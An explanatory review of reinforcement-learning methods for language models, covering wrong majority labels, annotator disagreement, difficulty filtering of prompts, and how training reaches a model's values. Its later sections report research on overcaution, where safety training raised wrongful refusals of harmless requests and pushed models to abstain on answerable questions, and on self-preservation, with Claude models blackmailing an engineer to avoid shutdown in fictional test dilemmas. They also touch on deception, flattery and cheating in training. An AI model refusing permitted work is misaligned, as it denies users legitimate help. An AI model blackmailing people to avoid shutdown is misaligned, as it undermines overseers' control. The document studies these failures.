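Some developers train without reference answers and reward each rollout that matches the most common answer in its group. When the most common answer is wrong, it still becomes the label. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models this way on about 17,400 maths problems. Accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The share of majority answers that were correct had been declining before the fall. Rewarding a wrong majority answer made that answer more common, which produced more wrong labels.

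When the researchers used the true answers to mask every prompt with a wrong majority, training stayed stable. This is good evidence that the wrong majorities caused the collapse. They also developed a method called CARE, which buys true answers for 20 percent of the prompts, keeps the majority answers it predicts to be reliable, and drops the rest. Average scores on six maths benchmarks were as follows:

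| Model | Untrained | Majority labels | CARE | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 14.9 | 23.2 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| 4 billion | 14.7 | 32.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 8 billion | 25.4 | 36.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Buying true answers for a random 20 percent and using majority labels for the rest gave the 4-billion-parameter model 32.2, hardly better than buying none. Wang and colleagues measure the value of a correction by comparing the list of eight advantages under the true answer with the list under the majority answer, and taking the length of the difference between them. Suppose the right answer is 15 and the most common answer in a group of eight is 12:

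| Answers in the group | Effect of the true label | Effect of the majority label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five say 12, three say 15 | Favours 15 | Favours 12 | 5.66 |
| Five say 12, the rest give other wrong answers | None | Favours 12 | 2.83 |
| All eight say 12 | None | None | 0 |

The two lower rows are zero-success prompts. With majority labels, training on the prompt in the middle row strengthens the misconception, so dropping that prompt would protect the model.

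Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, report a result that seems to contradict this. They had predicted that training on majority answers would do more damage where those answers were less reliable. On 60 AIME competition problems, where only 26 to 30 percent of the majority answers were correct, Qwen3-8B learned to solve four more problems and lost none it could already solve. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, where over 90 percent of the majority answers were correct, it learned to solve 145 more but lost the ability to solve 88.

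The proposed explanation is that a model can lose only abilities it already has, so wrong labels on problems it always fails can't lower its score on those problems. But the starting model reliably solved only eight of the 60 AIME problems, so it had little to lose. On the larger set, the model lost about 12 percent of the problems it had solved. At that rate, it would keep all eight by luck about 35 percent of the time. The count also covers only AIME problems, so it doesn't measure damage to other skills.

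Xu and colleagues used a milder training method than Wang and colleagues. They fine-tuned the model for three rounds, each on about 50 solutions that matched the majority answer, and discarded the other solutions. They also tried reinforcement learning on a different set of problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority. About 77 percent of the majority answers were correct in the first round, but the model collapsed into endless repetition in all three runs.

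In one of those runs, the accuracy of the majority answers rose from 77.9 to 85.1 percent, while the share of test answers cut off at the length limit rose from 47 to 96 percent. A developer tracking only label accuracy would have missed the collapse. Wrong labels may not have been the main cause, since Xu and colleagues didn't test other learning rates, and the same method stayed stable on easier problems with a shorter length limit.

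## Preferences on which people disagree

When people disagree about the right answer to a prompt, the label records one side's view, so the other side's answer counts as a failure. No one seems to have published a count of such prompts among those a model never gets right, so we don't know whether filters drop them unusually often. The available evidence is indirect and comes from how developers turn judgments into rewards, how often annotators disagree, and what happens when developers discard the hardest preference data.

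### How a disagreement becomes a label

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Six of ten annotators prefer a long answer that goes through the considerations, four prefer a short one, and the model always gives a short one. The result for a group of eight rollouts depends on how the developer turns the ten judgments into a reward:

| Source of the reward | Short answer | Long answer | Eight short answers |
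|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 1 | All fail, and a filter drops the prompt |
| Choice of one annotator, picked at random | 0 or 1 | The opposite | All fail (60% chance) or all pass (40%) |
| Share of people who agree | 0.4 | 0.6 | All score 0.4 |
| Rubric that asks for detail | 0 | 1 | All fail |
| Learned reward model | Varies with wording | Usually higher | Scores differ slightly |

Under the majority label, this is a zero-success prompt, with the same rewards as a maths problem that is too hard. If the reward is instead the share of people who agree, no rollout has failed, since four people in ten prefer each answer. But all eight rewards equal the group's mean of 0.4, so the advantages are zero and the model still learns nothing from the prompt.

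A learned reward model is a network trained on people's judgments to score answers. Its scores for eight short answers will differ a little with the wording, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales those small differences up to advantages of normal size. The group then produces a gradient, but it favours some short answers over others and has little to do with what the annotators disagreed about.

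If one of the eight rollouts is long, the majority label and the share-based reward both give it an advantage of +2.65. Under the share-based reward, the long rollout gets 0.6 and the other seven get 0.4. This makes both the gap from the mean and the standard deviation a fifth as large, so dividing one by the other gives the same result. Standard GRPO therefore trains the model as strongly toward the preference of a 60 to 40 majority as toward a unanimous one. Without the division, as in *Olmo 3*, the 60 to 40 preference would have a fifth of the effect.

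Filters for graded rewards could remove contested items even when the rollouts differ. *RLPR* (2025) drops prompts whose rewards have a standard deviation below a moving threshold, and *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026), a recipe for a document-reading model, also filters by the variance within each group of rollouts. Neither rewards an answer by the share of people who prefer it. If a developer did, the standard deviation could be at most 0.1 on an item that splits people 60 to 40, compared with at most 0.5 on an item where everyone agrees. A fixed threshold of 0.2 would therefore delete every 60 to 40 item.

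Recording who is asking can remove the conflict. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, sort users into preference groups and compare each reward with that group's past rewards instead of with the other rollouts. Suppose users who like detail have given an average reward of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If one of them gets eight short answers that all score 0, each answer has an advantage of −1 instead of zero. In a film recommendation task with four options, this method was right slightly more often than GRPO (65.8 percent compared with 63.8 percent). It works only if the developer knows each user's group.

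### Why annotators disagree

The necklace question comes from MultiPref, one of two datasets that *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses to study disagreement. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five. The paper counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

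They then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded the causes. A pair could have more than one:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| How to refuse a request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

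Most of these disagreements are about style, and relatively few involve moral or political values. Whether to refuse was a cause in only 4 to 5 percent of cases. The errors category covers mistakes in the model's responses that annotators missed or weighed differently, so it doesn't measure careless annotation. Identifying the causes also takes judgment, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same pairs separately.

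Some disagreement is accidental. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only items with at least four annotators, because a single dissenter among three may have clicked the wrong button. If each annotator makes such a mistake 1 percent of the time, one of three will do so on about 2.9 percent of items, and two of three on about 0.03 percent. A four-to-six split among ten annotators is therefore very unlikely to come from these mistakes, although a confusing question or unclear instructions could cause it.

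People may also accept several answers without disagreeing much. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts. Three participants judged each prompt, and each could accept any number of responses. For example, both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, can be acceptable dates for the country's independence. On 79 percent of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants, so recording only one winner would discard an answer that most annotators accepted.

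That percentage is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it may seem. Participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and if each judgment were independently a yes with that probability, about 80 percent of prompts would still have two or more majority-approved responses. The result does show that naming a single winner can make a widely accepted answer look wrong. The third response won on only 14 prompts but had majority approval on 73. If only the winner earned a reward, a model that always gave the third response would score zero on most of those 73 prompts.

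### What reward models learn from divided votes

Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry rule, under which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Fitted to all ten votes in the necklace example, the rule puts the long answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. A nine-to-one vote would give a lead of 2.2. If the developer first reduces each set of votes to its majority, both items become clear wins for the same side and the model can't learn the difference.

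In practice, even training on every vote doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between a reward model's two scores could identify the pairs on which people strongly disagreed. They measured this with AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, partly because a small gap can also mean that people found the two responses equally good. Models that predict a distribution of scores for each response reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, still too low to sort individual pairs reliably.

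On MultiPref, a language model used as a judge named a winner for 73.8 percent of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1 percent of the pairs on which they agreed. When annotators were split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge preferred the complying response 68 percent of the time. A developer who uses a judge like this for rewards gets a label that looks clear and no warning that people would have disagreed.

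Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the general problem as hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgments but that the reward model doesn't see. The annotator's identity is one example. They prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another one:

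BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b P(a over b)

Here A is the set of possible answers, |A| is its size, and the sum runs over every answer b in A.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about it and 20 percent gain 20 units. Including the information gives an average benefit of 3.2 units per user, but only one user in five votes to include it. The reward model therefore scores the more useful answer lower. More votes would not help, because each vote records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

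Hidden context can also come from the instructions that raters follow. Half of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, rank responses by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers found that the visible text could explain 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77 percent for the harmlessness half, but only 53 percent for the two combined. A developer can take a low figure as a warning that raters' preferences or instructions conflict, but can't tell from it which items are contested.

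### Dropping the hardest preference pairs

The closest thing to difficulty filtering for preferences comes from work on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. DPO generates no rollouts, so a pair that the model always gets wrong still changes it, usually by more than an easy pair does. Dropping such pairs removes training signal, unlike dropping a zero-success prompt in GRPO.

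Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, ranked pairs by difficulty in three steps. They split the data in half, trained a model on one half, and measured its loss on the other:

loss = −ln σ(gap)

The gap is how much more the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one after training than before, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry rule. The loss is averaged over three splits. A loss of 0.69 means training moved the model towards neither response, and a higher loss means it moved the model towards the rejected response.

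They then trained only on the easier pairs, in order of difficulty. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, they kept the easiest half. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 15.1 percent with ordinary DPO to 27.1 percent, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rose from 18.2 to 24.9 percent.

The researchers concluded, mainly from two results, that most hard pairs were beyond the model's capacity rather than mislabelled. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40 percent didn't prevent the drop in performance, and the best share of the data to train on rose with model size, from 64 percent at 3 billion parameters to 81 percent at 14 billion. But when they examined the three pairs with the highest loss, they judged two to be mislabelled.

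They didn't test whether people disagreed on the hard pairs, and the reversal experiment can't rule that out. If people are evenly split on a pair, the reversed label is no better or worse than the original. The experiment also can't rule out a sizeable minority of wrong labels. If 30 percent of the hard pairs were mislabelled, reversing every label would correct those and corrupt the other 70 percent.

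The method could also single out minority tastes, because a pair counts as hard when its label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response is written in a giggling, excitable voice. In one of the three hardest, the chosen response begins "Oh my gosh!" and the rejected one is a plain "Yes." That label may be a mistake, or the annotator may have liked the enthusiasm. The loss would be high either way, and a win rate from a single judge model wouldn't reveal that the filter had removed an unusual preference.

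Filtering also lowered the Mistral model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model scored 30.4 percent after ordinary DPO, 14.5 percent after training on the easiest half of the pairs, and 28.6 percent when 60 percent of the pairs were kept. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the loss of maths examples and partly to answers in the wrong format.

Other researchers reach the opposite conclusion about hard pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects the pairs with the smallest gap, arguing that the model can learn the most from them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) finds that pairs whose responses had similar quality scores made ordinary DPO worse, but argues that they are useful with a different training method. Similar scores can mean that the two responses are equally good, that people disagree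 about which is better, or that the difference is subtle, and none of these studies distinguishes between the three.

One experiment did use the votes themselves. Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026), in *RA-DPO*, trained GPT-4o to recognise sexist posts, using 5,536 posts that six annotators each had judged. On 665 of them, the annotators were split three to three. The table gives F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1:

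| Training posts | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.724 |
| Evenly split only | 665 | 0.653 |
| Mostly unanimous | 554 | 0.800 |
| Top half, ranked mainly by agreement | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| Random half | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| All | 5,536 | 0.821 |

Training only on evenly split posts made the model worse than no training. Training on 554 mostly unanimous posts worked well, so the small number of posts isn't the reason. A three-to-three vote has no majority, so the label depends on how someone broke the tie. But removing the split posts didn't help. The random half would have contained about 330 of them and did as well as the half with high agreement, within the margin of error. The test used the majority's labels, so it couldn't show whether the model got worse at predicting minority views.

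### Noise to remove, or information to keep

Developers have reasonable grounds for removing examples on which annotators disagree. Annotators misread questions and click the wrong button, an evenly split vote gives the model no consistent target, and a product often needs one policy on what to refuse. The original HelpSteer2 release left out pairs with high disagreement, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that the dataset at first included only average scores, with individual scores added later. Even *Diverging Preferences*, which treats most disagreement as genuine, recommends removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, because a judge would otherwise penalise models for a defensible choice.

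On the other view, disagreement is part of what the data should record. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on 1,761 prompt–response pairs. They trained seven models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. Compared with no training, toxicity changed as follows:

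| Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | −0.146 |
| Only pairs with full agreement | −0.039 |

The small size of the full-agreement set may explain much of the difference in the last result. Raters gave different scores to about 85 percent of pairs, so that set can have held only about 260 pairs. But averaging and taking one rater's score both leave a single rating per pair, and averaging reduced toxicity more than 1.5 times as much. The average includes information from people who disagreed, which one rater's score leaves out. However, lower toxicity is only one goal, and it doesn't show that the model represents a wider range of views.

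Much of the dispute depends on what annotators were asked to do. A dissenting answer may be wrong if the task was to apply a written rule, but there is no error to correct if the task was to give a personal opinion. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from 3,603 people in five countries and told them to rely only on their own opinions. Measures of agreement don't distinguish error from difference of opinion. The review *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that a developer can raise measured agreement by removing the annotators who disagree.

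A model trained on every annotator's vote may still not learn the minority's views. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models that predict each annotator's answers separately did better for people with popular opinions. Having more training examples from a person made no significant difference. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that annotators of online posts disagreed most about the line between hateful and merely offensive. Modelling each annotator separately widened the gap in performance on those borderline posts.

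### Ambiguous rubrics

When a developer uses a rubric, its wording can hide the disagreement. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, classified 12,147 grading failures from training runs on medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks. Language models had written both the tasks and the rubrics. A case counted as a failure when a judge that couldn't see the rubric preferred a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one.

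Ambiguous rubrics accounted for 29 percent of the failures, and for 35 percent in the medical runs. A typical criterion was whether an answer "mentions in some way" a point, so one grader could accept a passing reference and another could reject it. In another 14 percent of cases, the answer key was wrong, out of date, or allowed only one of several defensible conventions. Only the last of these three problems resembles a contested item, and the researchers don't count it separately. Better wording would fix an ambiguous criterion, as it did for some of the underspecified programming tasks.

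These failures also can't show how often ambiguous rubrics lead to zero-success prompts. Each failure involves two answers to the same task with different scores, so the sample contains only tasks with mixed rewards.

### Counting contested items

It isn't clear whether filtering should raise or lower the share of contested items. A model that firmly takes one side produces uniform groups, in which every response fails if the label favours the other side and passes if it doesn't. A filter that removes both kinds of group would drop the item either way. Ali and colleagues cite a comparison in which the preferences of 21 language models varied much less than people's, which makes uniform groups more likely.

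Other evidence suggests that prompts on which people disagree produce groups of rollouts with mixed results, which pass the filter. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had models classify texts using 64 differently worded prompts. A model's answers generally varied more on texts where the three human coders disagreed. But this variation was between wordings, and repeated rollouts on a single wording might vary less.

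Filtering may remove some contested prompts before anyone measures a pass rate. *Act Wisely* (2026), a recipe for models that work with images and tools, first removes prompts with severe ambiguity, then drops those that all eight rollouts solve or all eight fail. A count based on the final filter would miss the prompts removed by the first.

Researchers would need a training set with at least five individual judgments per item, and a model that answers each item many times, to count contested items properly. They could label the items by majority vote, sort them by whether the model never, sometimes or always passes, and compare the share of contested items in each group. Asking annotators to explain their choices, as *VariErr NLI* did, would help separate real disagreement from mistakes.

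Grading the same rollouts again against the minority's answer would be a further check that takes little extra work. If the model had been giving the minority's answer, a prompt with no successes would now pass every time, while a prompt that was too hard would still fail. A mislabelled prompt could also start to pass, but its annotators would mostly agree once they had explained their choices.

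## Which values the training can reach

Developers also use GRPO to shape a model's conduct, for example to make it refuse to help with a crime or admit that it doesn't know something. A judge model or classifier then replaces the answer key. Here "value" means a tendency to act in a certain way across many prompts, because nobody can observe a model's values directly. With pass-or-fail rewards, a group of responses that all pass or all fail gives no reward gradient, so GRPO can only strengthen a tendency that the model already shows sometimes. Graded scores weaken this limit, and other kinds of training can get around it.

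### How rare is too rare

If a model gives the desired response with probability p, a group of eight contains both desired and undesired responses with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, derive this formula for groups of any size. The last column below assumes that the model attempts the prompt six times in training, with eight rollouts each time, and that p doesn't change in between:

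| Desired response appears | Groups of eight with mixed rewards | Chance of at least one desired response in 48 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 5 | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 34% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

Training readily amplifies a response that the model gives one time in five but usually misses one that it gives one time in a thousand.

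This calculation covers a single prompt, but a tendency usually shows up on many. If the model gave the desired response one time in a thousand on each of 10,000 prompts, about 80 groups per pass through the data would contain that response. Those 80 updates could make it more common on the other prompts too. The prediction that training won't change a tendency is firm only if the model doesn't show it on any training prompt.

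GRPO also seldom penalises rare lapses, because a model that behaves well 999 times in 1,000 produces a mixed group only 0.8 percent of the time. In a million conversations, that model would still lapse about 1,000 times.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful requests with a pass-or-fail safety reward. In half of the groups of eight responses, every response was unsafe. On difficult requests, the responses stayed mostly unsafe throughout training but became more varied.

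They blame the second effect on the entropy bonus, a term in the loss that favours varied output whatever its content. Suppose that all the responses within the model's reach are unsafe and earn the same reward. The drift penalty and the entropy bonus then settle the outcome between them. Each response ends up with a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power

α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

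where λ_KL is the strength of the drift penalty and λ_H that of the entropy bonus. If the two are equally strong, α is 0.5, and two unsafe responses with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent move to 75 and 25 percent. A developer who adds the bonus in the hope of finding a rare safe answer may just get a wider range of unsafe ones.

A developer might not notice the problem. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that loss curves and accuracy can look stable while updates become ineffective. Restoring a gradient may not be enough. Chen and colleagues tried three published methods for handling uniform groups on Qwen3-8B, and none had a lower average safety error than plain GRPO (16.1 to 16.5 percent, compared with 15.5). These methods change the advantages but don't supply an example of a safe response.

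### Conduct that is already right

When all eight responses in a group are acceptable, their advantages are also zero, so the reward does nothing to preserve good conduct while updates from other prompts change the parameters. If the prompt stays in the pool, the reward takes effect again once lapses appear. But when the model lapses one time in 100, only 7.7 percent of groups contain a lapse, so the damage can grow for some time before correction becomes frequent. If the developer has deleted the prompt, the reward can't correct later lapses on it. Developers who permanently remove easy maths problems assume that those problems will stay easy, and the same assumption may be less safe for prompts that test conduct.

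*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows how far such erosion can go. The experiment used GRPO to train a model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The reward was 1 for a correct number, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong number. Below a certain penalty, the model kept answering. At 1.25 times that penalty, it abstained on 11 percent of the held-out problems that the starting model had solved in at most five of eight samples, and on 1 percent of the rest. At four times the penalty, it abstained on at least 99 percent of the held-out problems, including every one that the starting model had solved in all eight samples.

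Answering those easy problems would still have earned more than abstaining, so the pressure to abstain must have come from harder problems. The reward rule also explains why the model could get stuck abstaining. Once all eight rollouts are "I don't know", each earns 0, so the group is uniform again and the reward can't train the model to resume answering.

Safety training can erode helpfulness in a similar way. Chen and colleagues tested models on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused 0.4 percent of them before GRPO and 25.6 percent afterwards. At the starting rate, only about 3 percent of groups of eight responses would contain a refusal, so GRPO would have had few refusals to correct at first. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate rose only from 0.4 to 2.0 percent, so the damage isn't inevitable.

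Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced a training run step by step in *DeShortcut-Align* and found that wrongful refusals kept rising between steps 40 and 100, although the reward was already close to its maximum. They think the model had started to refuse whenever a prompt contained a sensitive word.

A drift penalty can protect good conduct when the reward doesn't. Chen and colleagues' method applies one only to harmless requests, and removing it raised wrongful refusals on XSTest from 1.2 to 6.6 percent. But the penalty can preserve only what the model already did before safety training, and only if the prompts stay in the training set.

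*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses another possible defence, which is to add artificial failures to an all-correct group. Adding one score of zero to a group of eight successes gives each success an advantage of +0.33, and adding eight zeros gives each +0.97. However, larger advantages did not improve performance, so a developer can't simply keep adding zeros.

### Scores that rarely tie

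Many developers reward behavior with graded scores from a judge or a learned reward model. As in the necklace example, such scores rarely tie, so a group can produce a gradient even if every response is unacceptable. Suppose eight responses all help with a crime, and seven score 0.10 while one, which leaves out a step, scores 0.12. The slightly less harmful response then has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a proper refusal would get among seven harmful answers, and training moves the model towards it.

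The outcome depends on how the judge scores responses, though both possibilities described here are conjectures. If scores rise steadily from full help with a harmful request, through partial help, to refusal, each improvement could make the next more likely, and training might eventually produce behavior the model never showed at the start. If the judge gives a little credit for a warning, the model may instead learn to attach warnings to harmful answers.

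*EchoSpec* (2026) measured a related effect in agents that search for evidence before answering. Correct, supported answers earned 1, abstaining on an answerable question earned 0, and wrong answers earned −λ. In a group with only abstentions and wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether λ is 0.1 or 10. Setting λ to 0.1 was meant to make abstaining only slightly better than a mistake, but within 50 steps the model abstained on 61 to 79 percent of the questions it could have answered from the evidence. Subtracting the mean without dividing restored the effect of the penalty's size.

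Small differences in score may also be random. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. If true quality varies within a group by a standard deviation of 0.01 and the noise by 0.03, noise accounts for 90 percent of the variance, and dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies it. Removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when a learned reward model gave the scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

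*RAGEN-2* likewise proves that the minimum error in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. For the same amount of noise, the minimum error is 100 times higher for a group whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05 than for one with a standard deviation of 0.5.

With pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation does little harm. In a group of eight answers with both passes and failures, the standard deviation lies between 0.331 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that the division can therefore change the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. When the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item, an answer that one person named can get the same advantage as an answer that all 40 named. The paper calls this a worst case, because training with this reward diverged on one model but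 worked on another with a control on length. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that the division barely affected scores in almost all of its tests, including simulated control tasks with continuous rewards. In most of these, the spread of rewards was similar across groups. The spread may differ more when some groups contain uniformly bad answers and others contain varied ones.

### When a failure stays uncorrected

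Reinforcement learning will not correct a persistent failure if the reward is pass-or-fail, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean, the model never samples an acceptable response, and nothing else in training leads it to sample one. The same can happen with graded scores if developers set every score below a threshold to zero or discard groups whose scores differ too little.

Deleting a prompt before training also removes any chance that the model will first succeed on it during training. In their work on safety training, Liu and colleagues removed every prompt with a measured difficulty of 0 or 1, meaning that the model always failed or always succeeded, and called such prompts "mathematically redundant". For models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, they then selected 400 harmful requests from the remaining prompts and added 220 harmless ones.

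Their proof is correct for the reward gradient of a uniform group, but it doesn't show that the group will stay uniform as the model changes. It also doesn't cover other terms in their loss, one of which teaches the model to give the same safe response when it can't see the markers that format the conversation. This term acts on every response judged safe, so a request the model always handles well would still contribute to training if they didn't filter it out.

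No one seems to have published a comparison of a model's values after training with and without difficulty filtering. The claim that filtering leaves bad conduct uncorrected, or good conduct unprotected, rests on the arithmetic and on experiments designed to test other things.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) estimated how many gradient-carrying groups a difficulty filter discards, using the mixed-group formula on 1,023 prompts for reasoning tasks. The 218 prompts that the filter flagged under all five random seeds made up 21 percent of the set but supplied 5 percent of the expected gradient-carrying groups. The 404 prompts flagged under at least one seed supplied 28 percent. Measuring repeatedly and dropping only the prompts flagged every time would therefore keep many useful prompts. But the estimate assumes fixed pass rates, so it ignores the possibility that a prompt becomes useful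 later. If conduct spreads between prompts more readily than maths skills do, that omission could matter more for values.

### Written answers, documents and other prompts

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a response that the model would never sample, because it raises the probability of a written answer directly. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with several such methods. One of them, ThinkSafe, trains a model on safe answers that the model has generated itself, and Chen and colleagues' own method, Beacon, uses the same answers as examples during GRPO. The table gives the share of harmful responses on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, and the share of wrongful refusals on XSTest:

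| Training | Qwen3-8B, harmful | Qwen3-8B, wrongful refusals | DeepSeek 8B, harmful | DeepSeek 8B, wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 0.4% | 52.3% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 2.0% | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| ThinkSafe | 9.1% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 1.6% |
| Beacon | 4.0% | 1.2% | 20.9% | 0.4% |

On Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning on safe answers worked far better than GRPO. On the DeepSeek model, GRPO left fewer harmful responses, but the model also refused a quarter of the harmless requests.

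Adding the safe answers to a partial version of Beacon raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests during training from 24 to 50 percent. A version without the examples, which had separate rewards for harmful and harmless requests and the drift penalty described above, also reached 50 percent, so the increase doesn't show that examples are needed to supply the missing successes. Adding the examples to that version did lower the average safety error from 4.7 to 1.9 percent.

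Some researchers use fine-tuning to make a response common enough to appear in GRPO's samples. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of doing this for the response "I don't know." Before reinforcement learning, one version of the model is trained to give that response on a random 30 percent of medical questions, and another is trained to give it on the questions the base model got wrong.

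*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, is the most detailed published account of changing a model's character with written material. It studies fictional dilemmas in which a model working as an agent can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think older Claude models misbehaved because most of their safety training consisted of ordinary chats, so the models fell back on ideas about AI from their original training text.

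Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant's answers also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such transcripts brought it to about 1 percent. Training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice worked equally well with one twenty-eighth of the text. That model also did better on a broader audit, which suggests the improvement wasn't confined to situations like the test.

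Researchers separately trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and on stories about AI systems acting well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. To see whether such gains would last, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller model, three of which had already been trained on the documents. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth throughout reinforcement learning.

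Improvement also spread from one kind of prompt to another during reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary chats about harmful requests. The tools were never useful for the task, yet the model improved faster on the dilemmas in which it acts as an agent. A model could improve in this way on a prompt it always fails, even if that prompt contributes no gradient.

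These experiments show that other training can change behavior, but they don't test whether it helps with zero-success prompts. If Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on every dilemma, about 86 percent of groups of eight responses would have had mixed rewards, so GRPO could have trained on those prompts directly. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misbehavior to safety training that hadn't covered such situations. A gap in coverage can leave a tendency unchanged however the algorithm treats groups with uniform rewards.

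Some evidence also suggests that transfer is unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas similar to those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

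Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report better transfer. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in simulated multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers had already described these failures and could measure them with public benchmarks. A safety prompt that a model always fails may be evidence of a failure nobody has described yet, and a developer who deletes the prompt without reading it loses that evidence.
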